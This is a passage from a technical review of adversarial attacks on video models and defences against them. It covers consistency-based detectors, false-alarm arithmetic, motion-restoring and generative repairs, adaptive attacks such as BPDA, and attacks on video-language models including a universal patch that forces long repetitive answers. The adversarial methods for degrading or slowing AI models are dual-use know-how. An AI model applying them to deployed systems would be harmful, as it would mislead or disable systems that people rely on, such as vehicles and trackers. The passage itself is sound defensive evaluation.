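The defenders' argument that consistency must weaken an attack has less support for detectors that use only the video. The three attacks tested by Song and colleagues evaded AdvIT most of the time, and the diffusion-based attack by Gao and colleagues misled unfamiliar classifiers more often than competing attacks while keeping the frames consistent. In *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, Koren and colleagues (2022) added a consistency term to an attack on flow networks and report that the attack became harder to detect while its effect was similar or stronger. They attacked the flow of chosen objects, such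 as vehicles, rather than any of these detectors, but their result contradicts the defenders' argument.

An independent measurement such as the vehicle's speed seems to constrain an attacker much more reliably, because a patch cannot change it.

### False alarms in continuous video

Even a detector that rarely errs on one frame can raise many alarms in a day. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of clean frames, its errors are independent, and three flagged frames in a 40-frame clip cause an alarm. The probability of a false alarm is 1 minus the probability of zero, one or two flags:

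$$1 - 0.99^{40} - 40(0.01)(0.99^{39}) - 780(0.01^2)(0.99^{38}) \approx 0.0075.$$

A 40-frame clip contains 780 pairs of frames. At 30 frames per second, an hour of video has 108,000 frames, or 2,700 clips, and the detector raises about 20 false alarms per hour. If an attacker alters one clip a day, the operator has to find it among nearly 490 false alarms.

The three-frame rule does reduce false alarms. If a single flag were enough, a third of all clips would cause an alarm, which is about 890 alarms per hour. Requiring four flags would reduce the false alarms to about two per hour, but more attacks would go undetected.

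These figures depend on the errors being independent, and in real video they usually aren't. A flickering lamp or a shaking camera affects several frames in succession. Pony and colleagues note that changes in lighting often shift the brightness of a whole frame, just as their attack does. To see the effect, keep the rate at 1% of frames but divide each clip into blocks in which the detector flags either every frame or none:

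| Frames in a block | Clips wrongly flagged | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 0.75% | 20 |
| 2 | 1.69% | 46 |
| 4 | 9.56% | 258 |
| 10 | 3.94% | 106 |
| 40 | 1.00% | 27 |

When blocks are four frames long, a single bad block triggers the rule. Longer blocks also trigger it, but there are fewer of them because the total number of flagged frames is fixed.

PAT creates some of this correlation itself. A camera flash that brightens one frame disturbs three transition frames, so a single flash can satisfy the three-frame rule. If every false flag came from such a flash, a false-flag rate of 1% of frames would mean 360 flashes per hour and up to 360 false alarms. A cut between two still scenes disturbs only two transition frames.

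PAT's published results also suggest that its errors cluster. If it detected each of 40 altered frames independently with a probability of 83.46%, it would find at least three in virtually every video. The reported video detection rate was only 88.25%, so the network must have missed nearly all of the altered frames in some videos. False flags may well cluster in the same way as these missed attacks.

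A designer should count false alarms per hour on long recordings from the intended camera that include flashes, cuts and changes of light. PercepGuard checks tracks instead of clips, so its false alarms need to be counted differently. At its 5% false-alarm rate, a vehicle that passes 20 tracked objects a minute would have about one false alarm a minute.

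## Repairing video by restoring consistent motion

Instead of only raising an alarm, Zhang and colleagues try to recover the correct label by changing the video until its frames agree with the estimated motion. In their system, RAFT estimates the optical flow and I3D recognises the action from the flow alone. The repair comes before both:

1. Estimate the flow between each pair of neighbouring frames.
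2. Use the flow to warp each frame back onto the one before it.
3. Measure the warping error and add a penalty for uneven flow.
4. Change every pixel value by 2 brightness levels in the direction that reduces this total.
5. If a value is now more than 12 levels from where it started, move it back to that limit.
6. Do all of this 20 times, then classify the result.

This is PGD run by the defender. For a received video $X$, the repair looks for a change $r$ that solves

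$$\min_{r}\; E_{\text{warp}}(X+r) + \lambda\,S(X+r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |r_i|\le 12,$$

where $S$ is the penalty for uneven flow. The penalty is weaker at strong edges in the picture, where one object may end and another begin. The formula contains neither the label nor the attack, so the repair needs no retraining and no examples of attacks.

### Why an attack leaves something to correct

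Noise can change I3D's label only by changing the estimated flow, but faint noise hardly changes the frames, so the false flow no longer matches them. Suppose a ball of brightness 200 moves 3 pixels to the right over grass of brightness 50. Warping with the correct flow puts the ball back where it was. If the attack changes the estimate to 3 pixels to the left, warping puts grass there instead, an error of about 150 levels. Noise limited to 8 levels per frame could cause an error of at most 16 by itself. Zhang and colleagues found much higher motion losses in attacked videos than in clean ones, and the repair brought those losses back down.

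Flicker leaves the patterns in each frame intact, so RAFT can still match them and the flow stays nearly correct. The warped frame then has the right content but the wrong colour, and the repair reduces the colour difference.

Suppose every second frame is 10 levels too bright and the flow is correct. The first step lowers the bright frames by 2 levels and raises the others by 2, which reduces the gap to 6, and the second step reduces it to 2. The repaired video is still about 5 levels too bright, but the brightening is now nearly constant, which does little harm. Each frame can change by up to 12 levels, so the repair can close a gap of up to 24. On 200 clips with the flickering attack by Pony and colleagues, the repair raised accuracy from 34.0% to 79.5%.

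Zhang and colleagues did not test a pattern printed on a surface. The repair would have nothing to correct in that case unless the pattern also corrupted the flow.

### Results against attackers who ignore the repair

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 test clips from each of two action datasets. The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly and the attack's limit, measured in brightness levels.

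| Videos | UCF-101, no repair | UCF-101, repaired | HMDB-51, no repair | HMDB-51, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| PGD, limit 4 | 14.7 | 78.5 | 8.8 | 59.5 |
| PGD, limit 8 | 10.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 53.9 |
| PGD, limit 16 | 6.2 | 54.5 | 5.2 | 40.8 |
| AutoAttack, limit 8 | 2.4 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 57.9 |

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that choose their own step sizes. The repair lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on clean UCF-101 videos and by almost nothing on HMDB-51. Adding random noise instead of applying the repair raised accuracy under PGD at a limit of 8 only from 10.5% to 10.9%, so the direction of the repair's changes matters.

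Random noise did much better against an attack that alters a single frame, raising accuracy from 34.3% to 59.1%. The repair raised it to 76.6%, so random noise provided more than half of the repair's benefit against this attack without estimating any motion.

The number of RAFT refinement steps an attack uses to compute gradients can change how robust a system looks. When the researchers used all 12 steps, the unrepaired system kept more than 20% accuracy at a limit of 8. When they used only 2 steps for the gradients and all 12 for the final answer, accuracy fell to 10.5%. The longer chain had made the gradients less useful, so the system had looked more robust than it was.

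### Does the defence stay effective against an attacker who knows it?

Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithm on their project page as "still effective" under adaptive attacks. They tried three such attacks, each with 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8, on 200 clips from UCF-101. The first subtracts the defender's motion loss from the attacker's objective, and the second subtracts the change in the flow. The third uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replacing the repair with the identity function when computing gradients.

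| Attack | No repair | Repaired | Repaired with several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Penalty on the motion loss | 28.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Penalty on changes in the flow | 64.5% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| BPDA | 18.5% | 20.5% | 25.5% |

The second attack was weak even without the repair. A classifier whose only input is flow can hardly change its output if the flow has to stay the same. This result therefore doesn't show that a classifier that takes pixels as input would resist the attack.

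BPDA removes most of the basic repair's protection, reducing accuracy to 20.5%, compared with 73.9% under ordinary PGD. The "no repair" column appears to show the unrepaired system's accuracy on videos made to defeat the repair, which would explain why it is higher under BPDA (18.5%) than under ordinary PGD (10.5%).

With several constraints, the repair yields 51 correct clips out of 200 instead of 37, a gain of 7 points over that 18.5%. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about $-1$ to $+15$ points, so a gain of this size could occur by chance even if the repair had no effect.

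A paired test could be tighter, because it uses only the clips on which the two systems disagree. Let $b$ be the number of clips that only the repaired system gets right and $c$ the number that only the unrepaired one gets right. For $n$ clips, the standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}}.$$

If the repair corrected 14 clips and spoiled none, the interval would be plus or minus 3.5 points, which comfortably excludes zero. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 16, the interval would be plus or minus 6.6 points, which barely excludes zero. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals, so readers cannot calculate the interval.

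A defender would learn more by comparing each system under an attack designed for it. Accuracy is 10.5% for the unrepaired system under PGD and 25.5% for the repaired system under BPDA. The 15-point gain has an interval of about plus or minus 6 points, even if the samples are independent. However, AutoAttack reduces the unrepaired system's accuracy to 2.4%, so PGD was not the strongest attack on it. A stronger attack may exist for the repaired system too.

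Each repair step uses only the sign of the defender's gradient. An attacker might find a stronger attack by replacing that sign with a smooth curve in the backward pass, so that the attack's gradient accounts for how the repair reacts to the noise. Exact gradients would not improve on BPDA, which already treats the derivative of the repair as the identity. Small changes in the input almost never change a sign, so the exact derivative of the whole repair is also the identity almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues report no attack that smooths the sign.

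The repair probably makes a successful attack somewhat harder, but an attacker who knows about it can still make the system misclassify about three quarters of the clips, so "still effective" is too strong a description.

### Do several constraints burden the attacker?

The version with several constraints also estimates the flow backwards in time, and between each frame in the first half of a clip and the one 32 frames later. All of these flows have to agree with the video. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker must then use part of the limited perturbation to satisfy the constraints, which leaves less for changing the label.

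The extra constraints raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5 points under all three adaptive attacks, but each gain is small for a sample of 200 clips, and accuracy on clean videos fell by 2.5 points. The argument also fits BPDA less well than the first attack, because BPDA has no separate term for consistency and only follows the classification loss after the repair.

They add that an attack that ignores the repair fails against it, while one that accounts for the repair works less well on an unrepaired system. Their own figures weaken this point. Accuracy on the BPDA videos was 18.5% without the repair and 20.5% with the basic repair, so an attacker who does not know whether the repair is running can assume that it is.

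The repair is also slow. In the faster implementation, one pass of a 64-frame clip through RAFT took 17.61 seconds and used 27 GB of memory. Such a clip lasts about 2 seconds at 30 frames per second. The repair needs 20 passes with gradients, although each uses fewer refinement steps.

### Shuffling the frames

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes nearly the opposite approach and deliberately disrupts the motion. The method fills each part of a new clip with a short run of frames from a random nearby position. For example, frames 10 to 12 might come from a run that starts anywhere between frames 6 and 14, except at frame 10. The classifier processes ten such clips, and the method combines its answers.

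This works because many action classifiers depend little on motion. Hwang and colleagues took 1,900 clips that four classifiers had all labelled correctly and replaced every frame of each clip with copies of a single frame. The classifiers still labelled 62.3% to 69.4% of these motionless clips correctly. Adversarial noise is more sensitive to order, since each frame's noise works best at its own position in the clip.

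Accuracy falls more when the label depends on movement. In a small artificial dataset whose eight classes differed only in the direction of motion, complete shuffling reduced accuracy to 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The method would therefore be poorly suited to gesture recognition.

With noise limited to 4 levels, shuffling raised I3D's accuracy from 0.3% to 94.1%. Against an adaptive attack that averaged gradients over random shuffles (EOT), accuracy was 97.6%, almost the same as on clean videos. Another classifier, X3D, had an accuracy of 37.6% under the ordinary attack and 52.2% under the adaptive one. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible orders for the adaptive attack to cover. But that attack did worse than the ordinary one on both classifiers despite being designed to account for shuffling, which suggests that it was working badly.

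Later tests support this suspicion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, report that shuffling kept 84.1% accuracy under ordinary PGD, but only 12.9% when the attack included BPDA and 5.9% when it also included EOT. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, attacked the classifier C3D with the adaptive method DiffHammer, and shuffling restored only 6% of the clips on UCF-101 and 5% on HMDB-51.

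The 2021 experiments already included a simpler way around the defence. Hwang and colleagues repeated one noise pattern in every frame, which reduced I3D's accuracy to 17.9% and X3D's to 8.3%. Shuffling the frames cannot remove the pattern because it is in every frame, but Hwang and colleagues did not test their defence against this attack.

### What averaging over frames removes

Averaging should have the same weakness, and *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* measures this for perturbations that protect videos of a person from imitation by video generators. The paper compares noise optimised separately for each video with a pattern designed to stay similar from frame to frame. Each frame of the pattern is the average of all earlier ones plus a new component.

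They then smoothed the protected videos across frames with three filters that neither perturbation had been trained on. The table shows how closely the generated face resembled the real person, as measured by a face recognition network. A low score means the perturbation still works. Unprotected videos scored 0.623.

| Smoothing over time | Noise optimised for each video | Consistent pattern |
|---|---|---|
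| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Box filter | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian filter | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.503 | 0.097 |

Smoothing undid most of the effect of the first perturbation but not of the second. The second, which used a consistent pattern, was weaker before smoothing, so there is a trade-off between initial strength and resistance to smoothing. Its scores even fell slightly after smoothing, but blur may have contributed, since the study gives no scores for smoothed, unprotected videos to rule this out.

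Training the perturbation to survive averaging was not enough by itself. Without the built-in consistency, the score rose from 0.010 before smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.313 after it. The experiments show that an attacker can prepare for smoothing without knowing the exact filter, but they concern video generators, so the numbers don't apply to action classifiers.

These filters average each pixel position over time, while the repair by Zhang and colleagues compares frames along the estimated motion. When the camera moves, a pattern fixed in the image remains after filtering but causes warping error, which the repair can reduce.

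### Rebuilding the video with a generative model

Generative repairs rely on what a model has learned about ordinary video, not only on inconsistency. VideoPure, by Jiang and colleagues, uses a video diffusion model. It partly covers the received clip with noise, and the model then rebuilds the clip, ideally without the perturbation. VideoPure adds the same noise to every frame to disturb the sequence less.

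VideoPure rebuilds the video in six steps. At each step, it adjusts the model's current estimate of the clean video with two loss terms. A motion term reduces the warping error, using flow from RAFT, and a spatial term pushes the estimate away from the received video. The classifier then labels seven versions of the clip, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction.

Jiang and colleagues tested the spatial and motion terms on 101 clips from UCF-101. Under PGD, adding the motion term to the spatial term did not change accuracy. Under TT, an attack that combines gradients from shuffled versions of the clip, adding the motion term raised accuracy from 51.4% to 55.4% when the attacker ignored the repair, but lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2% when the attacker allowed for it. These differences amount to four clips and two clips, so restoring consistent motion contributes little to VideoPure's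 results.

The results look impressive. With noise limited to 4 levels, PGD reduced one classifier's accuracy to 8.9%, and VideoPure raised it to 94.1%. With VideoPure, accuracy under PGD with BPDA was 100%, higher than the 96% on clean videos. When the limit rose to 16 levels, accuracy stayed at 100% under PGD with BPDA but fell to 73.3% under ordinary PGD.

An attack that corrects the classifier's mistakes is following a misleading gradient. The spatial term is probably the cause, because it pushes the output away from the input, while BPDA assumes the two are nearly equal. Jiang and colleagues say they want to make the attacker's optimisation harder, and the combined effect of the two terms fits that aim. Without voting, the terms raised accuracy under BPDA from 39.6% to 99.0% but lowered it under ordinary PGD from 94.1% to 85.1%.

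The cautious estimate of robustness is therefore the lowest accuracy under any attack, which for this classifier is 55.4%, under TT without any knowledge of the repair. VideoPure also classified 22 of 30 videos correctly under AutoAttack with BPDA, a test kept small because of the computing time.

Tang and colleagues use masked flow matching, in which "flow" has nothing to do with optical flow. It is a path from one video to another, along which the pixel values change gradually. The method first replaces a random part of the pixel values with noise, which breaks up the perturbation. A network then predicts the "velocity", the change needed to get from the masked video $x_0$ to the clean one $x_1$. In training, the network sees points along the straight line between them,

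$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and learns to predict $x_1-x_0$. If noise has set a pixel to 40 and its clean value is 140, the correct velocity is 100, and ten equal steps add 10 levels each. A second loss gives more weight to coarse structure than to fine detail, where much of the adversarial noise is.

When PGD used a limit of 8 levels, a version of the network trained on videos attacked with PGD restored an average of 87.5% of attacked clips on the two datasets. A version trained only on clean videos with random noise restored 83.5%. Under DiffHammer, the first version restored 22.0% and the second 32.0%, so learning the traces of one attack evidently helps little against an attacker who adapts.

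Even the 32.0% is an upper bound, because Tang and colleagues saved memory by computing the attack's gradients through 4 repair steps instead of 10 and averaging over only 5 random masks at a time.

The table compares the four repairs on UCF-101. The figures were measured on different classifiers and under different attack limits, so small differences between rows mean little. The FMVP row is for the version trained without attacks.

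| Repair | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | Lowest reported | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent motion | 8 | 84.0% | 73.9% | 20.5% | 20 passes through RAFT with gradients |
| Temporal shuffling | 4 | 95% | 84.1% | 5.9% | 10 runs of the classifier |
| VideoPure | 4 | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 8.5 seconds for 32 frames |
| FMVP | 8 | 96% | 78% | 31% | 1.44 seconds for 16 frames |

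The accuracy figures also have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues counted all test clips, including those the classifier got wrong without an attack. Jiang and colleagues counted only clips the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Tang and colleagues defined robust accuracy as the share of successfully attacked clips that the repair restores, which leaves out clips on which the attack failed.

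For video at 30 frames per second, FMVP takes nearly three times as long as the video lasts, and VideoPure takes about eight times as long. Each was measured on a single consumer graphics card, so FMVP might keep up with a live camera on faster hardware. The delay matters less for uploaded files, but an attacker preparing a file has time for many more attack steps than these tests used.

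## Checking whether video-language models use motion

The classifiers in the previous section receive dozens of neighbouring frames. Many AI agents instead use a general video-language model, which receives only a few widely spaced frames of a clip. Such a model may describe a clip correctly without using motion, in which case a perturbation that moves in an impossible way might not affect its answer.

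### What reaches the language model

Video-language models first sample frames from the video. A 10-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, and a model that keeps 8 evenly spaced frames gets one every 1.25 seconds. A hand that waves once every 1.25 seconds is in the same place in all 8, so it appears still. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways that models choose frames: even spacing, scene-change detection and learned measures of importance.

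An image encoder then divides each sampled frame into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. With patches 14 pixels wide, a frame of 336 by 336 pixels gives 576 tokens, and 8 frames give 4,608. The encoder need not record where an edge lies within a patch, so a movement of 2 or 3 pixels may hardly change the tokens.

Long inputs are expensive, so many models compress the tokens by pooling, for example by averaging each position over the $T$ sampled frames:

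$$\bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t.$$

This average does not depend on the order of the frames. Suppose a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 in three frames of a door opening. The average is 1, and it is also 1 when the door closes and the values are reversed. Models that keep each frame's tokens separate and in order preserve this information, so their language model can in principle compare frames.

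### Shapes that only movement reveals

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, built a benchmark that cannot be solved without comparing frames. SpookyBench has 451 videos of black and white dots. Inside a hidden word or object the dots move one way, and outside it they move the opposite way:

$$F_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}N_1(x,\;y+vt) & \text{inside the shape}\\ N_2(x,\;y-vt) & \text{outside it.}\end{cases}$$

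Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are fixed random patterns and $v$ is their speed. Each frame alone is noise, so the shape vanishes when the video is paused. A third group of videos comes from footage of real scenes, with dots that move in the foreground and stay still elsewhere.

Six people identified 98% of the hidden content. All 29 models in the main comparison scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. The Qwen models often answered "clock" or "coffee cup", whatever the video contained. The comparison covers models released by 2025, so anyone choosing a newer model would have to run the benchmark on it.

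The frame rate of the videos does not seem to explain the failure. Three people scored 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 0% at 1, while the four models in this test scored 0% at every rate. But sparse sampling could still explain the models' scores if their own samplers dropped the extra frames. People also scored 0% at one frame per second, so the same score from a model that samples that sparsely is little evidence of whether it can compare frames.

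Fine-tuning two of the models on up to 1,100 such videos did not help either, and both still scored 0%. Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two visual encoders, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, to decide only whether a clip contained a hidden shape. The encoders reached about 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers attribute these failures to the models' architecture.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The encoders stayed near 50% even on a training set of 100 clips, which a large network can normally memorise, so something may have gone wrong before or during training. One possible cause is image size. The dots are 1 to 3 pixels wide in frames of 960 by 540 pixels, but the encoders received frames of 256 by 256. If the frames were shrunk rather than cropped, each new pixel averaged about 8 old ones, which would have blurred many of the dots together. V-JEPA 2 processes several frames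 jointly, so its failure cannot come from processing frames one at a time.

Another kind of preprocessing made a large difference. Upadhyay and colleagues computed optical flow with a classical method and drew the boundaries between different motions onto the frames. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | Words | Objects | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 98.2 | 94.3 |
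| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with motion boundaries | 56.2 | 83.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B with motion boundaries | 51.0 | 70.5 | 1.8 |

So the videos contain the information, and both models can use much of it once it is turned into a picture. In the real scenes, limbs and other parts move in different directions, which breaks the boundaries into fragments.

SpookyBench tests only whether a model can separate a shape from its background by movement alone. Ordinary video contains other clues, so a model that scores 0% may still use the order of frames when it describes a door opening.

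### Faint noise that follows the scene

CAVALRY-V attacks video-language models without access to their weights. Its generator network adds up to 16 brightness levels of noise to each frame. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator against a small open model, InternVL2.5-1B, to make correct answers unlikely and to change the model's visual features. They trained it first on a large collection of captioned images, then on question-and-answer dialogues about images, and finally on groups of frames from the same video.

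On the benchmark MMBench-Video, the noise lowered the score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 1.88 to 1.70, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 1.59 to 1.39 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.45 to 1.25. The scores of all seven target models fell by between 6% and 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is the average advantage over the next best attack, not the drop in score. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the noise lowered the score by 0.18 points and the next best attack lowered it by 0.17.

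The more relevant number for a motion check is how well the noise follows the video's motion. Zhang and colleagues warp the noise $\delta_{t-1}$ along the optical flow and compare it with the noise in the next frame:

$$\text{NFC} = 1-\frac{\lVert W(\delta_{t-1})-\delta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta_t\rVert}.$$

Noise that moves exactly with the scene scores 1. Two unrelated patterns of equal size score about $-0.41$, because their difference is $\sqrt2$ times as large as either pattern. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, uniform random noise scored $-0.53$, and two other attacks scored $-4.07$ and $-5.99$.

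At 0.84, the mismatch between frames is 16% of the size of the noise. If every pixel used the full 16 levels, the typical mismatch would be about 2.6 levels, compared with 23 for unrelated patterns. A mismatch of 2.6 levels could easily be confused with sensor noise in a check based on warping error, as with the consistent attacks on video classifiers described earlier.

However, the score doesn't prove that the noise tracks surfaces. The generator processes each frame separately without measuring motion, and a smooth pattern could score well anyway because it changes little when it shifts by a few pixels. It is also unclear whether consistency made the attack stronger. Fine-tuning after the first stage did strengthen it, but the fine-tuning used the image dialogues as well as the video frames.

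In one example, the attack failed on a question about non-Newtonian fluids, apparently because the model could answer from stored knowledge. Questions that a model can answer this way don't test whether it uses the video.

### A patch that survives compression

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, try to slow a model down rather than make it answer wrongly. They use the model's weights to optimise a universal patch that makes it likely to produce a long, repetitive text and unlikely to output "yes" or "no" or end its answer. The patch sits in the same corner of every frame. On driving videos, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to a yes-or-no question grew from 2 tokens to an average of 394.6, and the time to produce them rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds.

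Tang and colleagues argue that pooling over time dilutes faint noise but not a concentrated patch. In a separate experiment, the same model produced 172.6 tokens when given a video with a patch 96 pixels wide. With faint additive noise it produced 2.0, no more than for a clean video.

Averaging over 16 frames would reduce noise in a single frame to a sixteenth of its size, and unrelated noise in all 16 frames to a quarter. A universal trigger is normally repeated in every frame, as the patch was. If the faint noise was also repeated, averaging would not have weakened it, and its low strength is the simpler explanation for its failure. Tang and colleagues did not test a model without the averaging.

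With 8 sampled frames instead of 16, the patch produced 371.4 tokens instead of 172.6, so sampling fewer frames to save computation may make this attack more effective. Token counts can only be compared within one experiment, because what seems to be the same setting gives 172.6, 394.6 and 487.25 tokens in different parts of the paper.

A motion check could flag the patch, which has zero optical flow while the road moves, but it would need an exception for the car's bonnet, which also stays still in the frame. Capping yes-or-no answers at a few tokens would take less computation and remove most of the delay without any analysis of the video.

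### Altering only some of the frames

The driving attack by Bin Jahlan and colleagues targets 60 frames of each video. An attack that alters only some frames depends on the model sampling them. If an attacker alters 60 of 1,200 frames and the model samples 8 at random, it receives no altered frame about two thirds of the time. In the nuScenes tests, each scene had only about 40 frames, so the attack presumably altered all of them. Its success rates on nuScenes were 83% against Video-LLaVA and 96.5% against Qwen2.5-VL, higher than the 71% and 84.2% on BDD100K.

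Bin Jahlan and colleagues say their second stage, which targets moving regions, is strong because the models rely on consistency between frames. The results for Dolphin, the model made for driving, don't fit this explanation well. On BDD100K, the second stage changed the success rate from 46.9% to 46.2% and lowered the similarity of the attacked frames to the originals from 0.93 to 0.82, where 1 means identical.

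### Reordered frames and repetitive answers

An attacker may not need to change any pixels. In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) added, deleted, replaced, reversed or shuffled the sampled frames and measured how often ten models gave repetitive answers, defined as those in which any sequence of five tokens occurs more than once.

This criterion is easy to meet, because a normal description may mention "the man in the blue shirt" twice. Even with unaltered videos, between 3% and 91% of answers met it, depending on the model and the number of frames. Changing the frames usually raised the rate. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average relative increase was between 67% and 108%.

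When an attacker could try up to 30 altered versions of a video that had produced a normal answer, the success rate for making the model repeat itself reached 98%. This is partly due to the number of attempts. If each version had an independent 10% chance of causing repetition, 30 attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Some answers ran on until they reached the token limit, mostly in the models that repeated themselves most, but Cao and colleagues describe most of the repetition as moderate.

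In a control experiment on one model, replacing two of 32 frames with frames from another video raised the repetition rate from 8% to 17%. Blurring or masking the same two frames, or adding noise to them, changed the rate by at most 2 percentage points. So the order and continuity of frames can influence what a model writes. This isn't evidence that the model understands motion, since its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same clips differed by at most 3 percentage points between videos with repetitive descriptions and videos without.

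### A test with reversed, frozen and shuffled frames

Anyone can test a model's use of motion by changing the frames and asking the same question again. High accuracy on ordinary clips is not enough, since the action classifiers in the shuffling experiments labelled most motionless clips correctly. The question must have an answer that depends on movement, such as whether a door is opening or closing. For a clip of a door opening, the versions are:

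| Version | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Frames in order | Opening |
| Reversed | The same frames in the opposite order | Closing |
| Frozen | One frame, repeated | Impossible to tell |
| Shuffled | The same frames in random order | Usually impossible to tell |

The reversed version is the most informative because it contains the same frames and has a definite correct answer. Suppose 80% of the clips show a door opening and a model always answers "opening". It scores 80% on the original clips but only 20% on the reversed ones. On any question with two possible answers, a model that ignores order gives the same answer for both versions, so its two scores add up to 100%.

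The clearest measure is the share of clips for which the model answers correctly on both versions. It is 0% for a model that ignores order, 25% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect model. The frozen version tests whether the model responds that it cannot tell. A confident answer to that version is a guess based on appearance or a bias learned in training.

Several details affect the result:

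- The tester should reorder the frames after sampling. If the file is reversed first, the sampler may pick different frames.
- The actions must look natural in both directions. Water flowing upwards would reveal the reversal.
- Only correctness should count. The repetition experiments show that shuffling can change the wording of an answer for reasons unrelated to motion.
- Questions that don't depend on order, such as the colour of the door, serve as a control. If those answers change too, the edit has disturbed the model in general.

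A model that passes the test uses the order of frames at the spacing tested. It may pass by detecting that the door is further open in the last frame than in the first, which doesn't require measuring displacement. Passing therefore doesn't show that the model would detect a sticker drifting against a wall. It also doesn't show that the model would still pass under attack, which the tester can check by repeating the test on attacked clips.

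A failure shows that the model's answers to these questions did not depend on frame order, but it does not show which step lost the information. If the model passes when given more closely spaced frames, the original frames were sampled too far apart. If it passes only when someone draws the motion onto the frames, it can use motion information but does not extract it from the frames on its own.

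### Supplying motion from outside

The SpookyBench overlay shows that an external program can supply some of the motion information a model lacks. The program must run on the full video before frames are sampled, because sampling discards the displacements between neighbouring frames. The choice of flow estimator also matters. Upadhyay and colleagues cite work by Tangemann and colleagues in which 40 optical flow networks failed to separate moving dots from their background, while a model of motion-sensitive brain areas did as well as people.

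An external check has the same blind spots with a video-language model as with any other model. Drawing the optical flow onto the frames also creates a new route for attack, because anyone who can disturb the flow estimate can change the frames the model receives.

A safer design keeps the motion estimate separate and compares it with the model's answer. If the model answers that a car is approaching but the motion estimate shows the car's image shrinking, one of the two is wrong, and the system can request more frames or pass the clip to a person. This check works only for answers that imply a particular movement, so it would miss a false answer about the colour of a traffic light.

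## Using motion checks in trackers, vehicles and robots

A robot's errors can accumulate because its movements affect what it sees next, whereas a model that answers questions about a clip cannot change what the clip shows. For example, a robot that misjudges the position of a cup moves its hand to the wrong place, so its next frame shows a different scene. If a patch shifts each movement of the hand by 1 mm in a random direction, and the robot makes 20 movements per second, the hand is typically about 6 mm off course after two seconds. If the shifts all point the same way, the hand is 40 mm off and may miss the cup. The average error per movement is 1 mm in both cases, so researchers who test robots measure how often the robot completes its task, rather than end-point error (EPE) or accuracy.

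When the system moves, its camera moves too. A defender can use wheel speeds or joint angles to estimate how much of the image motion comes from the camera, and a patch in the scene cannot falsify that estimate. But if a patch makes a robot turn left, its camera records the normal optical flow of a left turn. The flow matches both the joint angles and the command, so it does not show that the robot should have gone straight.

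### How a tracker's memory preserves an early error

Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, attacked SAM 2, a model that follows an object through a video after a user marks it in the first frame. SAM 2 compares each new frame with its memory of earlier frames and their masks. The attacker, who has the model's weights, runs SAM 2 on both the clean and altered video to find regions it might confuse with the target, such as another player in the same shirt. The attack then adjusts the faint noise added to the video to weaken the mask on the target and shift it towards those regions.

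One version adds the same noise pattern to every frame, limited to 8 brightness levels. The other alters only the first frame, by at most 4 levels. Tracking quality runs from 0 to 1:

| Altered frames | Tracking quality | Drifted off the target | Wrongly reported the target missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.68% | 0.42% |
| All | 0.420 | 10.83% | 15.77% |
| First only | 0.076 | 9.28% | 65.73% |

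Both versions of the attack cause more lost targets than drift, despite the paper's emphasis on similar objects. Those objects still matter, because quality under the first-frame attack was 0.291 when Gebremedhin and colleagues left out the term that shifts the mask towards similar objects.

The first-frame attack does more damage while using half as much noise. SAM 2 keeps the marked frame as a reference, so corrupting that frame affects every later comparison, and the unaltered frames that follow do not correct it.

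The detectors described earlier tend to miss both an altered first frame and a pattern repeated in every frame, so a motion check may not catch these attacks. A user could instead mark the object in several frames, start a separate tracker from each and compare the results. An attacker who did not know which frames the user would choose would have to alter more of the video, but Gebremedhin and colleagues did not test this.

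Two existing defences, retraining part of the network and reducing the influence of uncertain memories, together raised quality under the repeated pattern from 0.420 to 0.532, still far below 0.836. The noise also transferred to four trackers derived from SAM 2. All four use the same large version of the model, so this is weak evidence that the noise would transfer to an unrelated tracker.

### Can combining frames protect a vehicle?

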